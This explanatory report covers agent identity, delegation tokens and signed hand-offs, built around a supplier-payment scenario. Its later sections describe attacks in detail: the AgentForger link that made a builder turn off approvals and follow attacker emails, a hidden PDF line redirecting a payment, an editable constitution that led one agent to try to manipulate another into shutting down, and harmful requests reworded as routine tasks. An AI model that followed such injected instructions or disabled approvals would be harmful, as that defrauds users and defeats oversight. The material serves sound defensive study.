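Other files were too widely available before the agent arrived. An employee who can open thousands of documents will look for only a few of them, so a mistake in who can open a pay spreadsheet may go unnoticed for years. An agent can search everything it has access to in response to one question. If Omar asked Ledger how much the company spends on its delivery staff, Ledger might find the spreadsheet and answer from it in the channel. People could then learn the spreadsheet's contents without knowing where it was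 stored.

Slack's bot tokens and incoming webhooks stay active after the employee who installed the app leaves. So if Omar had installed Ledger's Slack app, Ledger could still read and post in its channels after his contract ended. This prevents a staff change from stopping payments, but it can also leave an agent running when nobody remembers why it has its scopes. Omar could also still post through a webhook if he had kept a copy of its address.

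By contrast, Slack says its older kind of bot user stops working when the company deactivates its creator's account, until someone else takes over ownership. This leaves less unattended access but causes sudden failures.

When an administrator deletes an agent identity or its blueprint in Entra, the paired user account stays in the directory until an administrator deletes it by hand, according to Microsoft's FAQ. The account can't authenticate, so it is much less dangerous than a working bot token. Microsoft's preview documentation instead describes the account as disappearing with its agent, so a company has reason to check whether it is gone.

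### AgentForger

An agent that an employee never meant to create can also gain access to connections the employee approved for another purpose. In June 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of security company Zenity, reported such a flaw to OpenAI and named it AgentForger. It affected Workspace Agents, which ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI's new workspace agents* describes as shared agents that carry out a team's tasks in ChatGPT or Slack.

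An employee normally creates one of these agents by describing it to a builder in ChatGPT. The employee then reviews the result, connects services such as email, decides which actions need approval, and publishes the agent. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain the description, and the builder began acting on it as soon as the page opened.

The attack worked only on someone who was signed in to ChatGPT, could use Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. After that person clicked the attacker's link, the builder did the rest:

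1. It created an agent and attached services that the employee had connected earlier, such as Outlook and Slack.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
4. It ran the agent immediately in preview mode, which used the employee's real accounts.

The employee saw no new permission request because the connections already existed. Each time the agent ran, it looked in the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker with a subject beginning "TASK". It followed the instructions in those messages and emailed back the results.

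This was a form of cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's link makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. The builder was also a confused deputy, since it used the employee's authority to do what the attacker wanted.

In a second article, Zenity Labs showed what the agent could do with one employee's access. The agent found terms for a company acquisition, a board presentation and a spreadsheet of employees' pay, and it collected passwords from Slack messages. It sent colleagues a Teams message from the employee's account, with a link to a fake login page. Zenity Labs chose these tasks to demonstrate the danger, so they don't show how much a typical employee's connections would expose.

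For Ledger, the Teams message is the most worrying part. If Dana had clicked such a link, the attacker's agent might have been able to request a payment through her chat account, and the request would have passed an ID check.

According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days, on 8 June, by removing the part of the web address that carried the instructions. Zenity published its findings on 23 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

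The fix stopped a link from giving the builder instructions. Zenity Labs also blamed the fact that a prompt could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. The fix alone doesn't correct that weakness, so an attacker who found another way to get text to the builder might still be able to switch off the approvals. A safer design would let only the employee change approval settings, on a separate screen that the builder can't operate.

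### Narrower grants and expiry dates

A company can limit all of these problems by granting less access. In Entra, administrators can grant a sensitive permission directly to one agent, and developers can leave it off the inheritable list. Ledger could then read contracts without Triage gaining the same access. But administrators would have to approve the permission again for each new agent that needed it, which inheritance was meant to avoid.

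Separate blueprints would limit the damage from a stolen secret. Microsoft recommends them for agents that different teams run or that use separate platforms. A company using them would have more credentials to protect and more templates to keep up to date. Microsoft also describes temporary agent identities that exist for only one task. These leave little access behind, but creating them while people wait adds an unpredictable delay.

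An expiry date removes access even if everyone has forgotten about it. An administrator can use an access package in Microsoft Entra to give an agent group memberships, permissions or roles for a limited time. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the agent's sponsor, a person accountable for the agent. The agent loses the access unless the sponsor asks for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If Ledger's sponsor missed the notice while on holiday, Ledger could lose access to the invoice system in the middle of a payment run. Access packages don't cover individual files that colleagues have shared, so the 110 leftover files in the earlier example would need a separate review.

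Microsoft has also introduced a preview policy for inactive agents. According to the documentation tracker, the policy notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This suits abandoned experiments, but it could disable an agent that runs only at the end of the financial year. It would not affect an agent that runs every day with far more access than it needs.

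These controls may also require a more expensive licence. Microsoft's earlier guidance listed an ordinary Entra licence for governing agents' access, but according to the tracker, newer guidance requires Agent 365.

### Someone to answer for the agent

Expiry works only if somebody can judge whether an agent still needs its access. Microsoft requires each blueprint and agent identity to have at least one sponsor. This role is separate from that of the owner, who manages the technical settings. A sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. Compass confirmed that sponsors had almost no technical control, so an attacker who took over a sponsor's account would gain much less than one who took over an owner's.

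If Dana sponsored Ledger and then left, her manager would become its sponsor. Microsoft's overview calls this transfer automatic, but Microsoft also lists it as a task that administrators add to a workflow for departing staff. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, agents transfer "silently". The manager could then be responsible for an agent they had never heard of. Microsoft rates setting up the notifications as medium effort.

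A group can also be a sponsor, though Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) limits which kinds of group qualify. For example, the finance team could sponsor Ledger, so that it would still have a sponsor if one person left. But each member might assume somebody else was reading the notices.

When staff leave, a company has to review more than their personal accounts. For Omar, it would list the Slack apps he installed, the webhooks he created and the blueprints he owned, then decide which it still needs. To keep Ledger running, an administrator should give it a new owner and replace any secret Omar could have copied. Replacing secrets takes planning, because Ledger will stop working if its software still has the old one. Disabling a whole blueprint is quicker in an emergency, but it stops every agent that depends on it, including those working properly.

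## How can one agent prove its identity to another?

Suppose Triage asks Ledger to pay the £18,400 invoice on Dana's behalf. Ledger needs proof that the request came from Triage, that Dana delegated this task, and that the request is fresh and unaltered. Engineers developed most of the methods for proving this before companies had AI agents, so that ordinary programs could identify each other. But many of these methods depend on one program being able to contact another directly, and in #supplier-payments every message goes through Slack.

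Nearly all methods of proving an agent's identity use digital signatures. Each agent's harness keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives other programs the matching public key. When the agent Triage sends a message to the agent Ledger, Triage's harness uses its private key to compute a signature from the message. Ledger's harness checks the signature with Triage's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but Ledger still has to find out whose key it is.

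### Names and certificates for programs

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs access to other systems. They wrote this draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It gives every agent exactly one identifier in a format from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an older and widely used system whose identifiers fit that format. Triage's might be:

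`spiffe://company.example/agents/triage`

The first part names the trust domain, within which one authority issues identities. The rest names the workload.

Anyone can type that line, so Triage also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a key. This could be a certificate, in which the company's issuing authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to Triage. Ledger then needs only the authority's public key in advance and can learn each agent's key from its certificate.

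Triage would get its certificate as follows:

1. When Triage's harness starts, the issuing service examines evidence about it, such as where it is running and whether anyone has modified its software.
2. If the evidence meets the company's policy, the service issues a certificate with an expiry time.
3. Before the certificate expires, the harness requests a new one, and the service can check the evidence again.

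If certificates lasted an hour, a thief who copied Triage's certificate and key could use them for at most an hour, even if nobody noticed the theft. A thief who still controlled Triage's machine could keep requesting new certificates, so the company would also have to detect the break-in.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Such a key usually lasts a long time, works for anyone who has it (as the stolen Moltbook tokens did) and doesn't identify the agent using it.

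The draft also forbids giving the model any of these credentials, so Triage's harness would hold the key and sign requests.

### Proving identity over a direct connection

If Triage can connect directly to Ledger, the two can use mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right bank. With mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and prove they hold the matching private key. Ledger can then attribute everything on that connection to Triage, and an outsider can't alter or replay the traffic.

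This works less well if the connection passes through a gateway or load balancer, which many companies put in front of their services. The gateway ends the first TLS connection and opens a second, so Ledger would see the gateway's certificate and have to trust its report of who had called. Ledger also can't pass the proof on. It can tell the payment system that Triage requested a payment, but it can't show the TLS exchange as evidence.

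### Signing each request

Triage can instead attach proof to the request itself, so that the proof stays with the request when it passes through a gateway. WIMSE has two methods for this, and both start with a workload identity token. The company's authority signs this token, which contains Triage's identifier and public key.

With the first method, Triage also sends a proof token that it signs with its private key. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the proof token includes:

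- the audience, meaning the party that should accept it (here, Ledger);
- an expiry time;
- a unique ID, which lets Ledger recognise a copy;
- a hash of the identity token, a short code computed from its contents that ties the two tokens together.

Someone who stole only the identity token couldn't make a valid proof. The proof can also contain a hash of another token, such as one that describes a particular payment.

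The second method uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Triage signs the type of request, the path, a hash of the body and the identity token. This protects the £18,400 directly, because changing the amount would change the body's hash.

Triage has to sign the server's address as well as the standard's "request target" field, which usually covers only the path and query. Suppose the company has a test version of Ledger and a live one, both accepting requests at `/payments`. If the signature left out the address, somebody could copy a request Triage had signed for the test version and send it to the live one, where the signature would still be valid.

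A signature alone doesn't stop replay either, since an exact copy has an equally valid signature. Ledger has to check the expiry time and remember which IDs it has already accepted.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Google started it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026).

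An agent that accepts tasks over A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, web addresses and authentication requirements for callers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to sign their cards but doesn't require it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that version 0.3 introduced the field for signatures and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them.

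Ledger's signature would cover the whole card except its signatures and certain fields left at their default values. Before signing, Ledger's software puts the card into a standard form with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Triage does the same before checking the signature, so differences in layout don't affect the result. If an attacker changed Ledger's web address in the card, the check would fail.

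However, the attacker could copy the card, change the address and sign the result with their own key. A card's signature can include a link to the public key, and the attacker could link to theirs. If Triage accepted any key a card linked to, it would accept the false card. Triage therefore needs a list of keys it already trusts, or some other way to confirm that the key belongs to Ledger's operator.

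The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare says that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity, which is more accurate when two agents first meet. Once Triage knows whose key it is checking, the signature does help to identify Ledger.

Even then, the card mostly protects Triage, which sends the task. Triage can use Ledger's card to avoid sending Dana's invoice to an impostor, but Ledger can't use it to check who is calling.

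Triage might have a signed card too, but that wouldn't authenticate its messages. The card could be months old, and anyone who can download it could send it to Ledger with a false request. A2A therefore requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. Triage gets its credentials by some other route and includes them in each request. They could be the certificates or signed requests described above.

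A2A also covers the case where Triage proves its identity but lacks Dana's approval. Ledger can pause the task, mark it `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. Triage can then ask Dana or, if another agent gave it the task, pass the question back to that agent. The specification recommends sending any resulting credential to Ledger by a separate secure route, because every agent that relays it might otherwise read it. Ghumare adds that the paused state doesn't authorise anything, and Ledger shouldn't assume an approval covers later messages about the same task.

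### Carrying Dana's authority in a token

OAuth 2.0 is the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may use someone's account. When the account holder agrees, an authorisation server issues the app an access token, which the app presents to the service that holds the account. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, extends this to a chain of programs.

For the invoice, the chain could work like this:

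1. Dana signs in to the company's authorisation server and authorises Triage to arrange the payment. Triage gets a token for use with Ledger, with Dana as the subject and Triage as the actor.
2. Triage sends the token to Ledger with its request.
3. Ledger sends this token to the authorisation server, along with one that identifies Ledger itself, and asks for a token that the payment system will accept.
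4. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy, then issues the new token.

If Ledger sent only the first token, the server could issue only an impersonation token, which would leave out Ledger.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796205900,
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "scope": "invoices.pay",
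  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/ledger",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/triage"
    }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the system that should accept it, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Dana is the subject. The outer `act` names Ledger, the current actor, and the inner one names Triage, the prior actor.

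Jones and colleagues say that the payment system must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only". The payment system can therefore allow or refuse the payment because of Dana or Ledger, but not because of Triage. A company that distrusts Triage has to restrict it one step earlier, when Ledger receives a token in which Triage is still the current actor.

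Dana's original token can also name who may act for her, in a field called `may_act`. If it named Triage and another agent tried to use the token, the authorisation server could refuse. But RFC 8693 leaves most rules for checking tokens to each company. It doesn't require the server to confirm that the two tokens in an exchange belong to the same task, so a server that skips this check might combine Dana's token from one task with the token of an agent working on another.

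Cancelling the delegation may not take effect immediately either. The exchange creates a new token without a lasting link to the old one, so if Dana withdrew her permission at 10:02, the payment system might still accept the new token until it expired at 10:05. Short expiry times limit this problem, and the RFC's example token lasts one minute.

The token above also permits more than one payment, because its scope, `invoices.pay`, doesn't specify the £18,400 amount or the supplier. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging an access token for a narrower transaction token when a request passes between a service's internal parts. Somebody who found the transaction token in a log file couldn't use it for another payment or raise the amount to £81,400.

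None of this determines what Dana meant on Monday when she asked Triage to clear the week's small invoices. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how an agent turns such an instruction into a list of permissions, but their draft allows the authorisation server to ask Dana for confirmation, for example by a notification on her phone. If she approves by clicking a button in the agent's own interface, the agent has to get the authorisation server to record that approval as a grant before acting.

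### What the 2026 drafts add

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but lacks common rules for extending a chain, checking it and deciding how much of it to disclose. Two authorisation servers could therefore follow the RFC and still handle Triage's entry differently. Several drafts are meant to fix this.

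*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) requires each entry to include both an identifier for the actor and the name of the authority or namespace it belongs to, because two companies could each have an agent called "ledger". The draft also recommends a label for the kind of actor, such as `ai_agent`. If the label is missing, a service with different rules for people and agents must not guess which kind the actor is.

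The profile also separates the agent from the app it runs in. A company might register one app with its authorisation server and run both Triage and Ledger through it, just as several agents can share one Slack app. Both agents would then share the app's ID, but their separate actor entries would tell them apart.

A server that adds an actor must keep the earlier ones unchanged. If the chain is too long, the server must refuse the request rather than silently drop an entry. McGuinness recommends support for at least four actors in chains that cross several organisations, and Dana's token has two. For sensitive access, the receiving service should check the subject and current actor as a pair. For example, Ledger might be allowed to pay invoices for Dana but not for her manager.

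The only evidence that Triage took part still comes from the authorisation server. An attacker who took over the server could issue a token that named Triage even though Triage had never taken part. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, proposes that each agent also sign its own step. Triage would sign a statement that named Dana, itself and the service it agreed the token was for. The payment system could check the signature with Triage's public key, which it must get from a source that doesn't depend on the authorisation server.

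The protection works only if the payment system requires these proofs, since a dishonest server could leave them out. Each proof also makes the token longer, and the payment system needs a trusted key for every agent involved. A proof covers the service Triage agreed to, not the particular action, so it wouldn't confirm the £18,400.

McGuinness describes a design by Prasad and colleagues in which agents also sign each step, but the authorisation server stores the signatures and puts only a short signed commitment in the token. This keeps tokens smaller, but the payment system can't check Triage's signature directly, and an auditor can check it later only if the server still has it.

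### Why this doesn't carry over to a chat channel

Triage and Ledger have no direct connection in #supplier-payments. Triage sends a request to Slack, and Slack creates a separate event for Ledger. This breaks each of the methods above in a different way:

- **Mutual TLS** would at best identify Triage to Slack and Slack to Ledger.
- **A signed web request** covers what Triage sent to Slack. Ledger receives a different request, which Slack wrote.
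- **An Agent Card** gives the web addresses where an agent accepts A2A requests. It doesn't by itself show which Slack account the agent uses.
- **An OAuth token** could physically fit in a message, but if it works for anyone who holds it, posting it would give Dana's authority to everyone who can read the channel.

Each agent therefore normally relies on Slack to identify who posted a message. That may be enough if Triage only asks Ledger to summarise last month's invoices.

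Slack's identification of the sender is weaker evidence when the request is for a payment. It doesn't show that Dana delegated the task, it can't distinguish between two agents that share one app, and it looks the same if a thief is using Triage's Slack token.

A company that runs both agents can avoid most of this by not using Slack messages to authorize actions. Triage posts "I've asked Ledger to pay invoice 2087" for people to read, and sends the actual request to Ledger over a direct connection with mutual TLS and an OAuth token. Ledger acts only on the direct request. These methods already exist, but the agents must be able to reach each other over the network, and an outside provider may not offer a suitable connection.

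### An illustration: a signed hand-off in Slack

If the request has to be sent through the channel, Triage can sign it separately. The design below is an illustration, not a Slack feature or a published standard.

Slack lets an app attach metadata to a message, in the form of an event type and some structured data. People don't see it in the channel, but other apps with the right access can read it. Triage's harness would first write the hand-off:

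```json
{
  "id": "handoff-7f3a",
  "from": "spiffe://company.example/agents/triage",
  "to": "spiffe://company.example/agents/ledger",
  "workspace": "T123ABC456",
  "channel": "C123ABC456",
  "task": {
    "action": "pay_invoice",
    "invoice": "2087",
    "amount": "18400.00",
    "currency": "GBP"
  },
  "on_behalf_of": "dana@company.example",
  "approval": "approval-5512",
  "issued": "2026-12-02T10:00:00Z",
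  "expires": "2026-12-02T10:05:00Z"
}
```

The harness then encodes the hand-off as one string, signs the string and attaches both to the message:

```json
{
  "event_type": "signed_handoff",
  "event_payload": {
    "key_id": "triage-key-4",
    "payload": "eyJpZCI6...",
    "signature": "k3Vw9Q..."
  }
}
```

The signature doesn't cover the visible message, because Slack replaces some characters with codes and can reformat links, and either change would make a genuine signature fail. Encoding the hand-off as a single string also prevents problems if software along the way changes the spacing or order of its fields.

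Ledger's harness makes these checks before the model can start a payment:

1. It checks Slack's own signature on the event and confirms that Triage's account posted the message.
2. It finds Triage's public key in a list that the company maintains, and checks the signature on the hand-off. It doesn't accept a key supplied in the message.
3. It compares the sender, recipient, workspace and channel in the hand-off with the actual ones.
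4. It checks that the hand-off hasn't expired.
5. It looks up the approval and confirms that Dana approved this invoice and amount for Triage to arrange.
6. It records the ID as used, or stops if the ID is already there.
7. It builds the payment from the signed data, not from the text of the message.

The fifth check is necessary because Triage, not Dana, signed the hand-off. Evidence from Dana herself has to come from a system she logged in to, such as the company's approval system or authorisation server.

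Now suppose an attacker's app can read the channel and copies the metadata. The attacker has also stolen Triage's Slack token, but not its signing key. The first check passes because the token is Triage's.

| Time | What Ledger receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Triage's original hand-off | Accepted, and `handoff-7f3a` recorded as used |
| 10:02 | A copy with the amount changed to £81,400 | Rejected because the signature no longer matches |
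| 10:03 | An exact copy in the same channel | Rejected because the ID has been used |
| 10:03 | An exact copy in another channel | Rejected because the channel doesn't match |
| 10:20 | An exact copy in the same channel | Rejected because it expired at 10:05 |

Ledger can delete a hand-off's ID soon after the hand-off expires, allowing a little extra time in case the agents' clocks disagree. If Triage sent 60 hand-offs an hour and each lasted five minutes, Ledger would hold about 60 × 5/60 = 5 IDs at a time.

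The record of used IDs has to survive a restart, though. If Ledger restarted at 10:02 and lost it, the exact copy at 10:03 would pass. If several instances of Ledger run at once, they need to share the record and to check and store each ID in a single operation. Otherwise two of them could each find the ID unused and pay the same invoice. This could happen without an attacker, since Slack may send an event again if an app is slow to acknowledge it.

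Because Ledger records the ID before paying, it can't simply accept the same hand-off again if the payment system then fails. It has to find out whether the money left the account and, if not, ask Triage for a new hand-off.

People in the channel can't see the signed data, so they couldn't tell if Triage's message mentioned £18,400 but its signed hand-off gave a different amount. The approval check would catch this for a payment, but other tasks may not have an approval record to check against. Ledger could post the details from the signed hand-off before acting, so that people see what it is about to do.

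The design also adds little protection if Triage stores its signing key next to its Slack token, because a thief might take both. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in protected hardware where available. Even then, an attacker who manipulated Triage might get it to sign a harmful request.

A WIMSE proof token already has equivalents for most of these fields, including its own audience, expiry time and unique ID. Kasselman and colleagues note that the format could also work for messaging systems outside the web, such as Kafka, which companies use to pass events between programs. But the proof-token draft currently specifies only how to attach a token to a web request, so somebody would have to define how to carry one in a Slack message and which Slack details it must cover. Until then, Triage and Ledger can use a private format, but an outside agent such as Devin wouldn't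 understand it.

### What is ready in late 2026

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange and HTTP Message Signatures | Published IETF specifications |
| SPIFFE | In wide use |
| WIMSE proof tokens | IETF draft |
| A2A 1.0 | Stable since March 2026, with optional card signing |
| Kasselman and colleagues' agent authentication draft | Adopted by the WIMSE group for further work |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Individual draft from April, due to expire on 1 November unless renewed |
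| Prasad and colleagues' actor chains | Draft from June, due to expire on 17 December |
| McGuinness's signed hop proofs | Individual draft from July, due to expire on 5 January 2027 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Concept paper from February |

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced furthest of those written specifically for agents. Its six authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE group adopted the draft, and its IETF page, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for all the functions that give agents identities and control their access.

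Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that it has approved the contents. The July version explains how to combine existing standards and identifies gaps, so a company could follow much of its advice now. It proposes no new protocol, and a company couldn't yet buy two agents that both claimed to support AIMS and expect them to work together.

The drafts on delegation chains are further from agreement. McGuinness compares the signed hop proofs with three other drafts, including the one by Prasad and colleagues. The four designs address overlapping needs, and McGuinness leaves discussion of how they might converge to the IETF's OAuth group. A company that built its payment controls around one design might have to replace that design.

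NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed a project on agent identity and invited comments. The comments can influence the project, but neither they nor the paper sets requirements that a company could test Ledger against.

A2A is ready to use, although support for it arrived at different times. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript software kit's support for version 1.0 became generally available on 22 July, four months after the specification. A company should check whether each agent verifies signed cards, since an agent can support A2A without doing so.

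Agents can already tag each other in Slack channels, and Slack has announced support for agents working with other agents. Tagging doesn't supply the missing proof, because the tagged agent still receives an ordinary Slack event. Before relying on a newer Slack feature for payments, a company should test whether it gives Ledger a credential from Triage and evidence of Dana's delegation, or only identifies the account that posted.

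## Is a message safe to act on once its sender is verified?

A signed hand-off lets Ledger confirm that a request came from Triage and that nobody changed it on the way. The signature doesn't show why Triage made the request. Triage reads messages and files that other people wrote, and any of those people could have included an instruction for it.

### From Omar's invoice to the bank

Suppose Dana has approved invoice 2087 for £18,400. The company requires approval for payments but not for changes to supplier records. Omar, who posts delivery paperwork in #supplier-payments, adds a line of white text to the invoice PDF. He writes that the supplier has changed banks and that its account number needs updating before payment, and he gives his own account as the new one.

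1. Triage reads the PDF to decide what to do with it, and its model treats the hidden line as part of the task.
2. Triage asks Ledger to update the supplier's account number. Triage's harness signs this request as it signs every other.
3. Ledger's harness checks the signature, the Slack account, the channel and the expiry time, and all of them are correct.
4. Ledger changes the account number in the supplier records.
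5. Triage asks Ledger to pay invoice 2087. Ledger finds Dana's approval and sends £18,400 to Omar.

Triage becomes a confused deputy at step 2, when it uses its standing with Ledger to pass on Omar's instruction. Ledger becomes one at step 4, when it uses its own right to edit supplier records on behalf of Omar, who has no right to edit them.

A message from a verified sender can still be unsafe to act on, because an attacker can control an agent without impersonating it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity*, a review of standards and research, that current methods authenticate an agent's "container", such as its token or certificate, but not its "content", which includes the model, its instructions and what it is about to do. If an attacker takes control of an agent through prompt injection, its credentials remain valid and the identity system cannot detect the takeover.

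Omar also doesn't need to break into the connection between the agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about several earlier attacks, in which a compromised agent passed on the attacker's instructions through its normal messages.

The attack still works only if Triage obeys the hidden line. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to control agents through text in the material they read. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met the organisers' conditions for concealing it. Across 13 models, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

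The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which would make their task easier than Omar's. But Omar can try again with every invoice. If he made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one worked would be about 10% at the lowest of those rates and 83% at the highest. His chance would be lower than this if he repeated tricks that had already failed.

### A constitution that an outsider could edit

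In Case Study 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues kept control of an agent beyond a single message. A researcher named Negev, who did not own the agent, Ash, suggested that they write a constitution for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The constitution was on GitHub, where Negev could keep editing it.

Negev then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. When someone reminded Ash to check what day it was, it emailed the agent Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Negev also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce the list.

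When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained its purpose, though nobody had told it to. One recipient was an agent called Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis followed the constitution, so the case shows that the link spread, but not that control did.

Ash sent the email and the link from its own accounts, so if Flux or Jarvis had checked the sender, the check would have correctly passed. They needed to know who could edit the document, and they couldn't learn that from Ash's identity.

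Agents can also pass on useful warnings. In Case Study 16, Natalie Shapira separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner, Andy, later reminded them to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was approaching them both the same way, starting with ordinary research questions and then making requests about their files. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked Andy how cautious it should be.

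The warning came too late to stop Mira from moving the file, but it could have prevented the next mistake. It also relied on the same trust that made the constitution dangerous, because Mira changed its policy after another agent told it that someone was suspicious. A manipulated Doug could have turned Mira against an honest colleague with a similar message. The exchange gave Shapira the idea for the false emergency that Ash later emailed to its contacts.

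### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried to make each model decode and run a program that gave an attacker remote control of a test computer. They delivered the same program to the models in three ways.

| How the command arrived | Models that ran the program |
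|---|---|
| A person typed it | 17 of 18 |
| The agent found it in hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent read the document and passed the command on | 18 of 18 |

Every model obeyed another agent, but most had also obeyed the person and the document. Of the three exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused only the document, while Llama 4 had refused both. The evidence that models obey an agent when they would refuse a person therefore comes only from Llama 4.

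The scoring also makes the results look more decisive than they are. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if it ran the program even once. A model that ran the program in 5% of independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 attempts. The agent that received the command also had the sole job of carrying out the other agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed for that reason rather than because it trusted agents in general. On the other hand, it obeyed a bare command, without the extra text that the researchers had used to mislead models in the other two tests.

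Nobody appears to have repeated this exact test on the leading models of 2026. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a narrower question with four small models. They gave a planning agent 30 harmful tasks and passed its output to a second model, three times per task. In some runs the second model received the output as an ordinary message, and in others its instructions said that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The table shows how often the second model complied.

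| Model receiving the task | Ordinary message | Described as approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41% | 57% |

None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the same model did both jobs, describing the task as approved raised compliance by 18 to 23 percentage points for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after correction. Claude again complied slightly less. A model's response to another agent's approval therefore seems to depend on which model it is and which model did the planning. The models had no real tools, so the tests measured only what they wrote. Another model judged the answers, and different judges agreed only moderately.

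The wording of the task had a more consistent effect. Liu and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as routine office work, so that "Transfer $5000 to attacker" became "Process vendor payment per invoice INV-2026-Q3". Across 114 scenarios, this raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and 24 for DeepSeek, but it had almost no effect on Claude.

This is a particular problem for Ledger because Triage's job is to turn messy documents into tidy tasks. If Triage writes "pay invoice 2087", the text gives even the most careful model nothing suspicious to refuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewritten requests may no longer have read as harmful. That is a weakness in a test of a model's judgement, but a company that relies on a model to catch bad requests faces the same difficulty.

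The planner helped mainly when it refused the task. In one set of runs with a Claude planner, GPT-4o-mini complied 6% of the time after the planner refused and 79% of the time after it wrote out steps. Without a planner, GPT-4o-mini complied with the rewritten requests 64% of the time. If Triage misses Omar's instruction, Ledger could be less likely to spot it after reading Triage's tidy summary than if it had read the invoice itself.

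Other experiments give mixed results. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between six agents worked 31% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks typed in by a user, though the two groups used different attacks. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that models playing a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests from a higher-status one. But in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), most attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the other two didn't repeat it. In the same study, a prompt sent to agents connected by the A2A protocol failed in all five trials, then succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

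More recent models also obey people they have no reason to trust. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran OpenClaw with real test accounts on Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram. An unverified member of a group mentioned the agent and asked it to do something harmful, such as transfer cryptocurrency. These group-chat attacks succeeded with all five models tested, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Across the whole benchmark, where most attacks used email and documents, success rates were much lower, at 11% to 30%. An allowlist would have kept out the strangers, but it wouldn't keep out Triage, which belongs on the list.

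### Agents that recruit other agents

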